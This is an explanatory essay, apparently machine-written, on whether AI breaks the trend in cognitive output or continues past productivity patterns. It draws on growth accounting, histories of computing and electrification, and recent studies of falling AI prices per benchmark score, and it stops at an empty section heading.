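# Whether AI is a break in the rate of cognitive output or a continuation of earlier productivity trends

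## What a discontinuity in cognitive output would mean

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from huge bodies of text and then produce text, code, calculations and plans on request. They came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they have made many kinds of cognitive work much faster and cheaper. Economists and AI researchers disagree over whether this is a break with everything that came before or the next stage in a long series that includes electricity, computers and networks, each of which also made some kind of work far cheaper.

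The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what counts as a "break" and which quantity to measure. The price of a service can collapse while a country's output barely changes, and growth can speed up for ten years and then fall back.

### From cheap thinking to national output

Cognitive throughput is the amount of usable thinking work (text, code, analysis, proofs, decisions) that people and machines produce per unit of time. Until recently it depended on how many people were available and what they knew. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) compares the change to cloud computing. Firms can now obtain some cognitive services without having a particular person at hand, just as they can rent computing power without owning the machines.

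Throughput includes only usable output. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Tokens are easy to count, but a thousand pages of flawed proof contain many of them and add nothing to throughput. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little human input.

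*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmark scores. A model that scores higher because its developers spent more on computing has not raised productivity, which would require more output for the same cost.

Between a cheaper token and a richer country lie several links, and gains can go missing after each of them.

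| Link | What it counts | Why a gain may not reach the next link |
|---|---|---|
| Price of machine thinking | Cost of a constant quality of machine output | Models may still fail at the tasks that matter |
| Tasks completed | Which tasks, and how long, AI can finish | Workers must check the result and do everything else in the job |
| Output per worker | Usable work per person per hour | Reviewers, laboratories or customers may not keep up |
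| Output of a field | Software shipped, theorems proved, cases closed | The field may be a small part of the economy |
| Output of the economy | Goods and services per hour worked | – |

Official statistics cover the bottom row. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* publishes both, and connects them through an identity that goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

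growth of labour productivity ≈ TFP growth + (capital's cost share × growth of capital per hour) + (labour's cost share × growth of labour composition)

Labour composition means the skill and experience of the workforce. In an invented example, capital accounts for 40% of costs and labour for 60%. Capital per hour grows 2.5% a year, which adds one percentage point to growth in output per hour. Labour composition improves by 0.5% a year and adds 0.3 points. If TFP grows 0.7%, output per hour grows 2%.

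AI can affect any of the three terms. A boom in data centres raises capital per hour, so labour productivity can rise while TFP stays flat. TFP is a residual that also picks up better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms, so a rise in TFP is weak evidence about AI in particular. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes general government, households and the non-profit institutions that serve them from its business-sector figures, because statisticians estimate the output of those sectors mainly from what they pay their staff. A series built that way shows little productivity growth whatever happens. The headline figure would therefore hardly change if a ministry did its cognitive work twice as fast.

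The Bureau of Labor Statistics states quarterly growth in output per hour at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace had lasted a full year. A 0.5% rise in one quarter therefore appears as about 2%, and so does a measurement error of 0.5%.

### Jumps, faster growth and accelerating growth

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a series that its earlier behaviour would not predict. Estima, an econometrics software company, distinguishes breaks in the level alone, in the growth rate alone, and in both. In economics, a level effect is a one-off gain after which growth returns to its old rate, and a growth effect is a permanent rise in the growth rate.

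*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a level effect. Better light made workplaces safer and more productive, and productivity grew faster while bulbs spread. Once every workplace had them, the extra growth stopped, but productivity stayed at its higher level. The electric dynamo boosted growth for longer because it let factories abandon their central shafts and belts and rearrange production, and because it kept improving. The compound microscope made research more efficient. The paper describes the dynamo's longer boost as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, which suggests that even a growth effect lasts only as long as follow-on inventions keep coming.

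While a technology is still spreading, a one-time rise in output can look identical to a permanent rise in growth. Suppose an economy grows 2% a year and adopts, over ten years, a tool that eventually raises output per hour by 10%. Growth would run at about 3% for the decade, then return to 2%. A tool that permanently raised growth to 3% would produce the same data for those ten years. Fifty years after the start, output would be 10% above the old trend in the first case and 63% above it in the second. Four years of AI data, however good, cannot distinguish the two cases by growth rate alone.

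Some researchers consider a more dramatic pattern, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Under exponential growth the rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. In the simplest hyperbolic case, where the rate is proportional to the level, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, and the quantity would become infinite after 40 years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, as a possible result of AI systems that speed up AI research. They add that in finite systems frictions usually bend such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. They also think a series of transformative changes may describe the future better than one great step.

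Growth can accelerate without a jump, and whether the acceleration counts as a break depends on the baseline. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that world GDP over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve. An AI-driven acceleration could therefore count as a return to that long-run trend, even though it would be a break from the trend of the past half century.

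### Measuring a jump in years

"Bigger than expected" is not much of a measure, since a 10% gain is routine for computer chips and extraordinary for national output per hour. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* offers a common unit. AI Impacts, a research group, studied past technologies in order to judge how likely sudden progress in AI might be. It asks how many years the earlier trend would have needed to deliver the same progress, and subtracts the years that actually passed. For a series on an exponential trend this comes to:

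years gained = ln(actual level ÷ level on trend) ÷ ln(1 + earlier yearly growth rate)

A series that grows 2% a year and jumps 10% above its trend has gained ln(1.10) ÷ ln(1.02), or about 4.8 years of progress. If the trend is a straight line, the gain is the distance above the trend divided by the annual increase. In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. It makes 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

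AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals at least a hundred. The faster a link in the chain is already improving, the bigger the jump needed to meet these thresholds. With a 2% annual trend, output per hour would have to reach 22% above its expected level to gain ten years, and more than seven times that level to gain a hundred. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending on them and more efficient algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. A ten-year jump there would require an extra factor of ten billion, so a new product could be far better than last year's and still not count as a break.

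The result of this measure can depend on which earlier trend the researcher chooses. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 if the expected trend is linear or exponential, and none if it is hyperbolic. The group therefore reserves the label "robust" for departures from a trend that was clear beforehand, and a researcher judges which ones qualify.

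The measure also works better for jumps than for changes in the rate of progress. When two jumps come in a row, AI Impacts treats the faster pace as a new trend from the third data point on, so later progress at that pace no longer counts as a discontinuity. The printing press shows why one should look at both. Book production in Western Europe jumped, but the lasting change was that its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

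### A break at one link, a continuation at the next

Nuclear weapons are the starkest case in the collection. AI Impacts estimates that they brought about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. They brought no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is thin. Both measures are reasonable, so whether nuclear weapons count as a discontinuity depends on which one is used. Penicillin, one of the most famous breakthroughs in medicine, did not produce a jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

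AI Impacts looked at 38 trends. Of the 16 that track a feature of a product, such as the height of a building, 13 contained a jump of at least ten years. So did two of the six trends that come closer to what the product is for, such as cotton ginned per person per day, and one of the eight in rarer categories, which include whole industries and society at large. These proportions fit the idea that breaks become less common as one moves from what a device can do towards what people get from it. But the numbers are small, and the researchers picked trends in which they suspected jumps, so the proportions are weak evidence about technology in general.

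A jump in one field's output looks much smaller in national output, partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a field makes up 5% of the value of national output and suddenly doubles its output with no extra hours. If the field used to grow 2% a year, that is about 35 years of growth at once. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights each product's growth by its share of total value, so if the field's share stays at 5%, national output rises by about 3.5%, which is less than two years of ordinary growth.

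The loss can be just as large within a single job. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) defines total cognitive output as a sum over tasks, using machine productivity for the tasks AI has automated and human productivity for the rest. Output then makes a step change whenever machines are far more productive than people on many tasks. But adding tasks together assumes that more of one makes up for less of another. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, all of them required, and AI does five of them a hundred times faster. The sum rises about fiftyfold, but the job still takes five hours and three minutes, so the worker finishes almost twice as many jobs as before, which is still a large effect.

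Total cognitive output can also break from its trend when none of its components does. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If human thinking work grows 4% a year and machine work grows tenfold a year, starting from a thousandth of the total, then the total grows 5% in the first year, 13% in the second, 80% in the third and over 400% in the fourth. Both components keep growing at their old rates throughout. Steady progress in AI is therefore compatible with a sharp break in cognitive output, provided that machine work can substitute for human work. If it cannot, the total behaves more like the ten-task job.

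### Who expects what

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a step change. They argue that once the total amount of machine thinking rivals that of humans, research effort will grow so much faster that a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years.

In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute expects a disappointing continuation of earlier productivity trends. He thinks the world would be lucky if AI matched even the brief productivity surge of the computer age, because people with scarce expertise must check what AI produces. Baily and colleagues allow for a milder version of this view, in which generative AI matters about as much as the earlier information technologies already included in the historical trend.

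Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept a break in capability but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier called AI "normal" in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), but they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply a small impact.

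These positions conflict less than their tone suggests, because they concern different steps between AI capability and economic output. One could accept both Kapoor and colleagues' view of capability and Frey's view of this decade's output per hour. The main disagreement is over whether some of those steps will continue to need people. If AI systems learn to check work and reorganise firms as well as they draft documents, most of Frey's bottleneck disappears and the additive arithmetic of MacAskill and Moorhouse starts to apply.

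In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) doubt that technical knowledge can settle such disputes. They sort the debate over human-level AI into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and trace the split more to beliefs about how technology develops over long periods than to disagreements about the machines. Their view seems right for forecasts about systems nobody has built. It is less persuasive for the price of a token or the output of a call centre, which anyone with the data can compare with what earlier technologies did.

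## How electricity, computers and networks changed productivity

Calculation was the first kind of thinking work that machines made almost free, and economists have had decades to study the effects. Electric motors similarly made mechanical power cheaper in factories, and historians can trace their adoption there from the first motor to near-complete use. Both cases give a baseline for AI by showing how far the price of an input can fall before output responds and how long the response lasts.

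### The price of a calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, has the longest record of computing prices. It compares 253 machines, by price and speed, with a person working by hand. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds, and multiply two in 80 seconds, has a computing power of one.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a microprocessor, so Nordhaus combined several. For machines built before the mid-1940s, he mostly used the time they took to add. (A 1909 report by the manufacturer Burroughs found that a clerk with an adding machine needed a minute and a half for figures that took nine minutes by hand.) For machines from the next thirty years, he used a formula that combines speed with memory and word length, and for recent machines he used suites of standard programs, such as file compression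 and chess. He linked the tests through reference machines. On his scale, a person calculating by hand rates one, and the VAX 11-780, a computer that rates one on a common modern scale, rates about 150 million. A machine twice as fast as the VAX therefore rates about 300 million.

Errors could accumulate across the many links in the chained index. As a check, a colleague had an ordinary Dell PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct comparison, the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion on the chained index. The two estimates are close for a series that covers a century and a half.

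Nordhaus then calculated the cost of owning and running each machine per unit of computing power. This gives a quality-adjusted price, which is the price of a constant amount of performance, whichever product supplies it. Before the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, probably about as fast as the rest of the economy. Using a statistical test, Nordhaus dated the break in this trend to 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well.

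In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. This must be a logarithmic rate, like those in his earlier study, because a literal fall of 53% a year would have cut the price by a factor of about 10²⁴, far beyond the range of his chart. The logarithmic rate means the price fell about 41% a year and halved roughly every 16 months. Computers therefore broke the earlier trend in the price of machine thinking, at least for arithmetic.

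### One surge in seventy years

Output per hour in the United States took a very different course.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Fall in the price of calculation, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.8% | 30–36% |
| 1973–95 | 1.4% | 19% in 1975–85, then 52% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 46% |
| 2005–19 | 1.4% | Still rapid, slower from the mid-2010s |

The productivity rates are averages of Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for nonfarm businesses, ending with the bureau's release *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. The price figures in the first three rows are Nordhaus's estimates by decade, converted to ordinary percentages.

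Productivity growth and the fall in computing costs hardly move together. Calculation got cheaper fastest between 1985 and 1995, when productivity growth was still weak. After 2005, productivity growth halved again while computing kept getting cheaper. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which accounts for new chip types and cloud computing, finds that the fall in the cost of computation slowed only from the mid-2010s, about ten years after productivity growth did. Slower progress in hardware therefore cannot explain why the productivity surge ended.

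The Bureau of Labor Statistics dates the surge to 1997–2005 and finds that output per hour grew 1.6 percentage points a year faster in those years than in 1981–97. Companies buying more equipment explains only part of this, since about 0.6 points came from more capital per hour and 1.0 from total factor productivity (TFP). Both contributions then shrank. The 2008 financial crisis probably worsened the slowdown, but growth had already fallen below its long-run average in 2006.

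The size of the surge depends on the baseline. Output per hour grew as much in the nine years to 2004 as it would have in about twenty years at the 1973–95 rate, which left it some 16% above the old trend. But annual growth of 3.1% was only slightly faster than the 2.8% of 1947–73, when few firms had a computer.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University is the best-known advocate of the view that computers raised productivity growth only briefly. Gordon and Sayed (2024) measure growth of 3.3% a year during what they call the "dot.com" revival of 1996–2004, and only 1.1% in 2010–19, the slowest decade in American records. Murray (2018), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, finds a similar drop, from 3.2% to 1.3%, using slightly different dates and a slightly different part of the economy. Gordon has also argued that fundamental inventions are becoming rarer, which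 would make another revival less likely. He has a public bet with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson on productivity growth in the 2020s.

Gordon's description of the surge fits the data up to 2019 well. Growth returned to its earlier rate of 1.4%, as it would after a one-time rise in the level of productivity. His explanation is harder to test because there is no agreed way to count fundamental inventions.

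### Solow's paradox

In 1987, as personal computers were spreading through offices, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David identifies three explanations. Some economists thought the statistics were missing the gains. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. A third group, including David, thought the gains would be large but would take decades to arrive.

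Simple arithmetic supported the sceptics, because in the late 1980s computers were still too small a part of the economy to add much to its growth. David reports an estimate by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987–93, in which hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew 17% a year, while software earned about 0.7% and grew 15%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives a contribution to growth of only 0.26 percentage points a year, despite the collapse in computer prices.

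David accepted the arithmetic but thought it missed the larger puzzle. TFP grew about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. A small contribution from computers does not explain why growth from other sources nearly stopped. TFP also grew hardly any faster between 1929 and 1966 than between 1890 and 1929, although the price of calculation began to fall steeply in the 1940s.

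Part of the trouble was how offices used computers. During the 1980s firms replaced computers built for one job, such as word processing, with general-purpose PCs, and many of those PCs were used to emulate cheap terminals connected to a mainframe. Even writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to fix the equipment. David thought such chores could use up all the time a computer saved, though he doubted this was typical. He also pointed to gains that would not show up in the statistics, such as being able to make airline reservations by phone all night.

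### How factories electrified

David based his case for patience on the history of electricity, an older general-purpose technology. Such a technology comes to be used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Thomas Edison opened central power stations for electric lighting in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share reached about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, but did not pass half until around 1919, nearly forty years after Edison's first stations. Ten years later it was close to 80%.

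Early electric motors changed little about how factories worked. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes the earlier system. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire plant. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order the work required. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. In the 1890s, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

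The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Owners could not remove the shafts until unit drive gave every machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and rewire one department without stopping the others. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the slow change largely to the old plants, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Cheap power also came late, because regional utilities cut their real prices substantially only after about 1914.

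Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main branches of manufacturing. Over the decade, TFP rose 76% in manufacturing but only 22% in the private economy as a whole.

Electricity was only one cause of the national surge in productivity. David and Wright stress that mass immigration from Europe had ended and that hourly industrial wages in the 1920s were 50–70% higher in real terms than a decade before, which gave employers strong reasons to economise on labour and keep experienced staff. Plant-level evidence helps to separate these causes. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that, in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not. Wages in those plants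 also rose, though labour's share of income fell. Some of the benefit was therefore available well before the national surge to firms that could get a power connection and a loan.

In defence of his analogy, David gave two reasons why computers could take as long as electricity to raise productivity, even though they got cheaper far faster. First, businesses buy working systems, and raw calculation is only one component of them. Sichel estimated that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9% a year in 1987–93, close to the 7% a year for electric power over 1899–1948. Second, the speed of the change depended mostly on how fast people could rebuild everything around the machine. The price of AI output is also the price of a component, so the same caution applies to it.

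David wrote in early 2000 that a surge might still come, when most economists were waiting to see whether the recent pick-up would last. The surge soon showed up in the figures. He had also warned against inferring a timetable from the past. The fast growth that began in the 1920s lasted, on David and Wright's account, into the 1970s, while the computer surge ended after about ten years.

### The productivity J-curve

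Statisticians do not count all the effort that goes into reorganisation as investment. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson based their "productivity J-curve" on this gap. Sytsma (2025) explains the accounting in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, a primer from the research organisation RAND. If a company spends $100 million on a factory, the national accounts record an investment, but if it spends the same sum on developing an AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff, much of that appears as an ordinary running cost, as though it had created no lasting asset.

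Suppose a firm produces 100 units of output a year with a fixed number of staff hours. It moves some staff from ordinary work to reorganising the business, so measured output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls 5%. But those staff have produced new procedures and know-how worth 5 units, so true output is still 100. When the reorganisation is complete, they return to ordinary work and output rises to 110. Measured productivity rises 15.8%, because measured output has gone from 95 to 110, although the true gain is 10%. Over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

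The distortion comes from changes in the share of effort that firms divert to unmeasured projects. If a firm always diverts 5% and its true output rises from 100 to 110, its measured output rises from 95 to 104.5, which is also 10% growth. The J-curve therefore mainly distorts measured growth at the start and end of a wave of adoption. It makes a new technology look worse than it is at the start and better than it is at the end, so the theory is as much a reason to distrust a boom as a slump.

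Unmeasured investment probably explains only a modest part of the Solow paradox. By 1995 output per hour was about 26% below the level that the 1947–73 trend would have reached. To account for the whole gap, businesses would have had to put around a quarter of their output into projects that statisticians missed. The timing also fits poorly, because productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, and as late as 1979 computers provided less than 1% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment.

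The J-curve is also hard to apply to AI because measured output falls to 95 in the first year whether or not the firm's reorganisation succeeds. David had noted that some of the effort in any such transition goes into approaches that fail. Weak productivity figures are therefore not evidence that a boom is coming, though they are compatible with one.

### Whether AI will do less than computers did

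In a piece published by Social Europe, Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that AI will match even the productivity surge from computers, because it is less reliable. PCs, email and the web made it quicker to calculate and to find, store and send information, without changing the result. A document found online was the same as the library's copy, and a spreadsheet added up its inputs correctly even if the inputs were wrong.

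A language model's mistakes can look right, so experts have to check its work, a burden Frey calls the "verification tax". The net gain is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent checking. His example is the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations in a bankruptcy court. The firm's own review missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers caught them. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and so run short of people who can check the work.

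Computers never did the whole job. A spreadsheet sped up the arithmetic in a sales forecast, but a person still had to write the forecast. Baily and colleagues describe generative AI as producing complete artefacts such as text, computer code and mathematical proofs. Frey's argument likewise starts from the claim that AI automates the production of cognitive output itself. This means AI can save a much larger part of the working day, which leaves far more time for any extra work that comes with using it.

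Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on a report, two of them on calculating and looking things up. A computer that eliminates those two hours lets the analyst finish 25% more reports. An AI that drafts the entire report raises output further if checking and correcting the draft takes less than eight hours. If it takes four, the analyst finishes two and a half times as many reports as before. For Frey to be right about a task like this, checking has to take nearly as long as doing the work. That is plausible for a delicate legal filing or a change to a large, badly documented program, but much less so for a routine letter or a formal proof that software can verify. Some of the checking also isn't new, because partners in law firms read their associates' drafts long before AI.

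Frey also makes the computer age look smoother than it was. Spreadsheets were as accurate in 1987, when Solow could find no sign of them in the statistics, as they were in 1997, so reliable machines were not enough to produce a surge. David's account of the office letter suggests that computers also created extra work in support, maintenance and fiddling. This weakens the contrast between computers and AI, but it gives little reason for optimism about AI, which needs reorganisation and checking as well. Baily and colleagues point out that machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones all matured during a period of modest productivity growth, which is a reason for caution whether or not AI makes errors.

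The computer-era surge left output per hour about 16% above its earlier trend after nine years, a smaller gain than the term "computer revolution" suggests. If thinking work takes up half of all paid hours, AI would match that gain by saving a little over a quarter of the time people spend on such work, after subtracting the time spent checking AI's output.

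## How cheap and how plentiful machine thinking has become

Nordhaus could track the price of a calculation from hand reckoning to the microprocessor because a calculation is the same product in every decade. The quality of machine thinking, however, keeps changing. A new language model usually sells for about as much per token as the models it surpasses, so token prices are a poor guide to what buyers get. To measure how fast machine thinking is getting cheaper, researchers have to hold its quality constant, and their answers depend heavily on how they do it. Of two studies from the autumn of 2026, one finds that the price falls 13-fold a year and the other finds a fall of about 40% a year.

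### The cheapest way to a given score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measures the cost of a fixed level of performance. Roodman and Luke Emberson, of the research group Epoch AI, took five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. They searched across models, settings for how long a model reasons, and limits on the tokens it may use.

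The relevant measure is the cost per question, which can differ a lot from the price per token. Suppose one model charges $1 per million tokens and needs 10,000 tokens to answer a question, while another charges $10 per million and needs 500. The second costs ten times as much per token but only half a cent per answer, compared with a full cent for the first, so it sets the price of an answer.

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The fall is slower on game-based puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster on mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. The decline has also had long pauses. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics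 problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold fall. (The release date they give, 31 January, is that of the smaller o3-mini, so that is probably the model they priced.)

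The price in the example fell much faster than the average, since a 13-fold fall each year amounts to only about 47-fold over 18 months. Some of the difference may come from OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026. OpenAI said in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it was passing on savings from running the model more efficiently. If the four hundredths of a cent reflects that cut, the fall at Luna's original price was about 145-fold.

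The cost of reaching a performance level falls fastest when the level is new, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If models stopped reaching new levels, the 13-fold average would gradually fall towards the rate for old ones.

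In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that how fast prices fell could depend heavily on the level of performance chosen. Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given level fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch doubted that they would last.

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asks how much of the fall in price is subsidy, since investors let AI companies sell at a loss. The subsidy would have to be very large to explain the fall. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies covered their costs at the start and now charged only a tenth of them, the underlying cost would still have fallen about 220-fold, or sixfold a year.

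The other, more serious objection comes from a commenter named Mira, who argues that the price of finished work includes retries, software that checks the output and a person who signs it off, and that this price falls far more slowly. Suppose an answer costs 30 cents and checking it takes $5 worth of someone's time. If the answer becomes free, the total cost falls by less than 6%. Roodman's series measures the price of a machine's attempt at a known standard, so it cannot show what a firm pays for a usable answer.

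### Faster than which technology?

Roodman and Bye compare AI with other technologies that became much cheaper. They find that the price of AI is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity.

These multiples are ratios of logarithmic rates. The log rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a price falls in a year, so a price with a log rate of 0.7 roughly halves every year. AI's price falls by a factor of 13 a year, which is a log rate of 2.57. TechSpot reports that battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is a log rate of 0.14, so AI's rate is about 18 times that of batteries. Likewise, "six times faster than compute" means AI's price falls by the same factor in one year as computing's did in six.

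The result depends on which years of the older technology are compared. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the periods Epoch AI used. In the table below, the rates for those periods are calculated from Roodman and Bye's multiples, and the other rows use figures from Nordhaus and David.

| Technology | Period | Log fall per year | Years to match one year of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at fixed performance | 2021–26 | 2.57 | 1 |
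| DNA sequencing | 2001–22 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 0.43 | 6 |
| Computing (Nordhaus) | 1940–2014 | 0.53 | 4.8 |
| Computing, fastest decade (Nordhaus) | 1985–95 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 0.14 | 18 |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 0.05 | 54 |
| Electricity (David) | 1899–1948 | 0.07 | 36 |

Nordhaus's average fall in computing prices of 53% a year is a log rate, and using it reduces AI's lead over computing from a factor of six to 4.8. If the 53% were a compound yearly fall, it would equal 0.76 in logs and the lead would be only 3.4. Computing's best decade gives nearly the same answer, and is arguably the fairer comparison for a technology with about five years of prices. Those five years are partly extrapolated, because the detailed AI data start in 2023.

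On any of these baselines, AI is getting cheaper faster than computing did over any full decade. Even the slow rate for two-year-old performance levels, a 4.7-fold drop per year, is about three times computing's long-run average when both are measured in logs.

It is less clear whether the fall in AI prices counts as a break, because the result depends on which period of computing it is compared with. By AI Impacts' measure, three years of AI price falls equal 14.5 years at computing's average pace. That gain of 11.5 years just passes the ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. Compared with computing's fastest decade, the gain is only 7.5 years, which is below the threshold.

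Both calculations also combine two different products in one series. Before language models, no machine could pass a graduate chemistry exam at any price, so the cost of having a machine do it has no earlier trend. The larger jump may have been that machines became able to do it at all.

### A price index for the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examines how prices changed across the market, including the many models that are never the cheapest at anything. The study covers text and code models that companies sell by the token through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model. Zhu gathered 21,024 list prices that 86 companies charged for 3,208 models, and used 4,605 benchmark scores to build a scale of capability.

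Zhu compares two kinds of price index, one of which is the matched-model index. It follows each model's own price from month to month and averages the changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in the consumer price index. A new model enters the average only in its second month, when it has an earlier price of its own, so the index never compares its price with that of the model it replaced.

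A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality. In Zhu's version:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

The coefficient β is how much the log price rises with each extra unit of capability. The month effects measure how prices change when capability stays the same.

Suppose the only model on sale in January costs $10 and has a capability of one. In February a model with a capability of two replaces it, also at $10. A matched-model index shows no change because no model was on sale in both months. If other data show that an extra unit of capability normally adds 50% to the price, the February model would have cost $15 at January's prices. The hedonic index therefore falls by a third.

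From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index falls at a log rate of 0.07 a year, or 7%, and the hedonic index falls at 0.51, or about 40%. The 95% interval for the hedonic rate is wide, from 0.11 to 0.89. All of the hedonic fall comes from better models. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logs, but capability improvements were worth 0.58 a year at market rates, which leaves a net fall of 0.51.

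The index fell in steps, with half of the fall in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 it rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. At the average pace it would have fallen by about 0.30, which lies outside the interval, so the pause looks real by this measure. It may not have lasted, because OpenAI cut the price of Luna on the second-last day of Zhu's window, probably too late to affect the index.

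The rate also depends on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on Zhu's scale, and six of the nine that Zhu could test behave differently for models released in different years. This would happen if their questions had leaked into the training data of later models, inflating those models' scores. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of models (the correlation is 0.998), but it lowers the central estimate from 0.51–0.89 to 0.34–0.38, depending on how Zhu treats measurement error.

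The ranking can stay the same while the index changes, because a hedonic index depends on how much better one model is than another, and a ranking gives only their order. Leaked questions would also be a problem for Roodman's method, because a cheap model that has memorised parts of an exam can reach the required score without being able to do new work of the same difficulty.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it uses. Of the three series, two rise, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year in logs, and one falls by 0.48. All three intervals include zero, so the data do not show that the price per task fell. The estimates are limited because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to all earlier months.

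### Why the two rates differ so much

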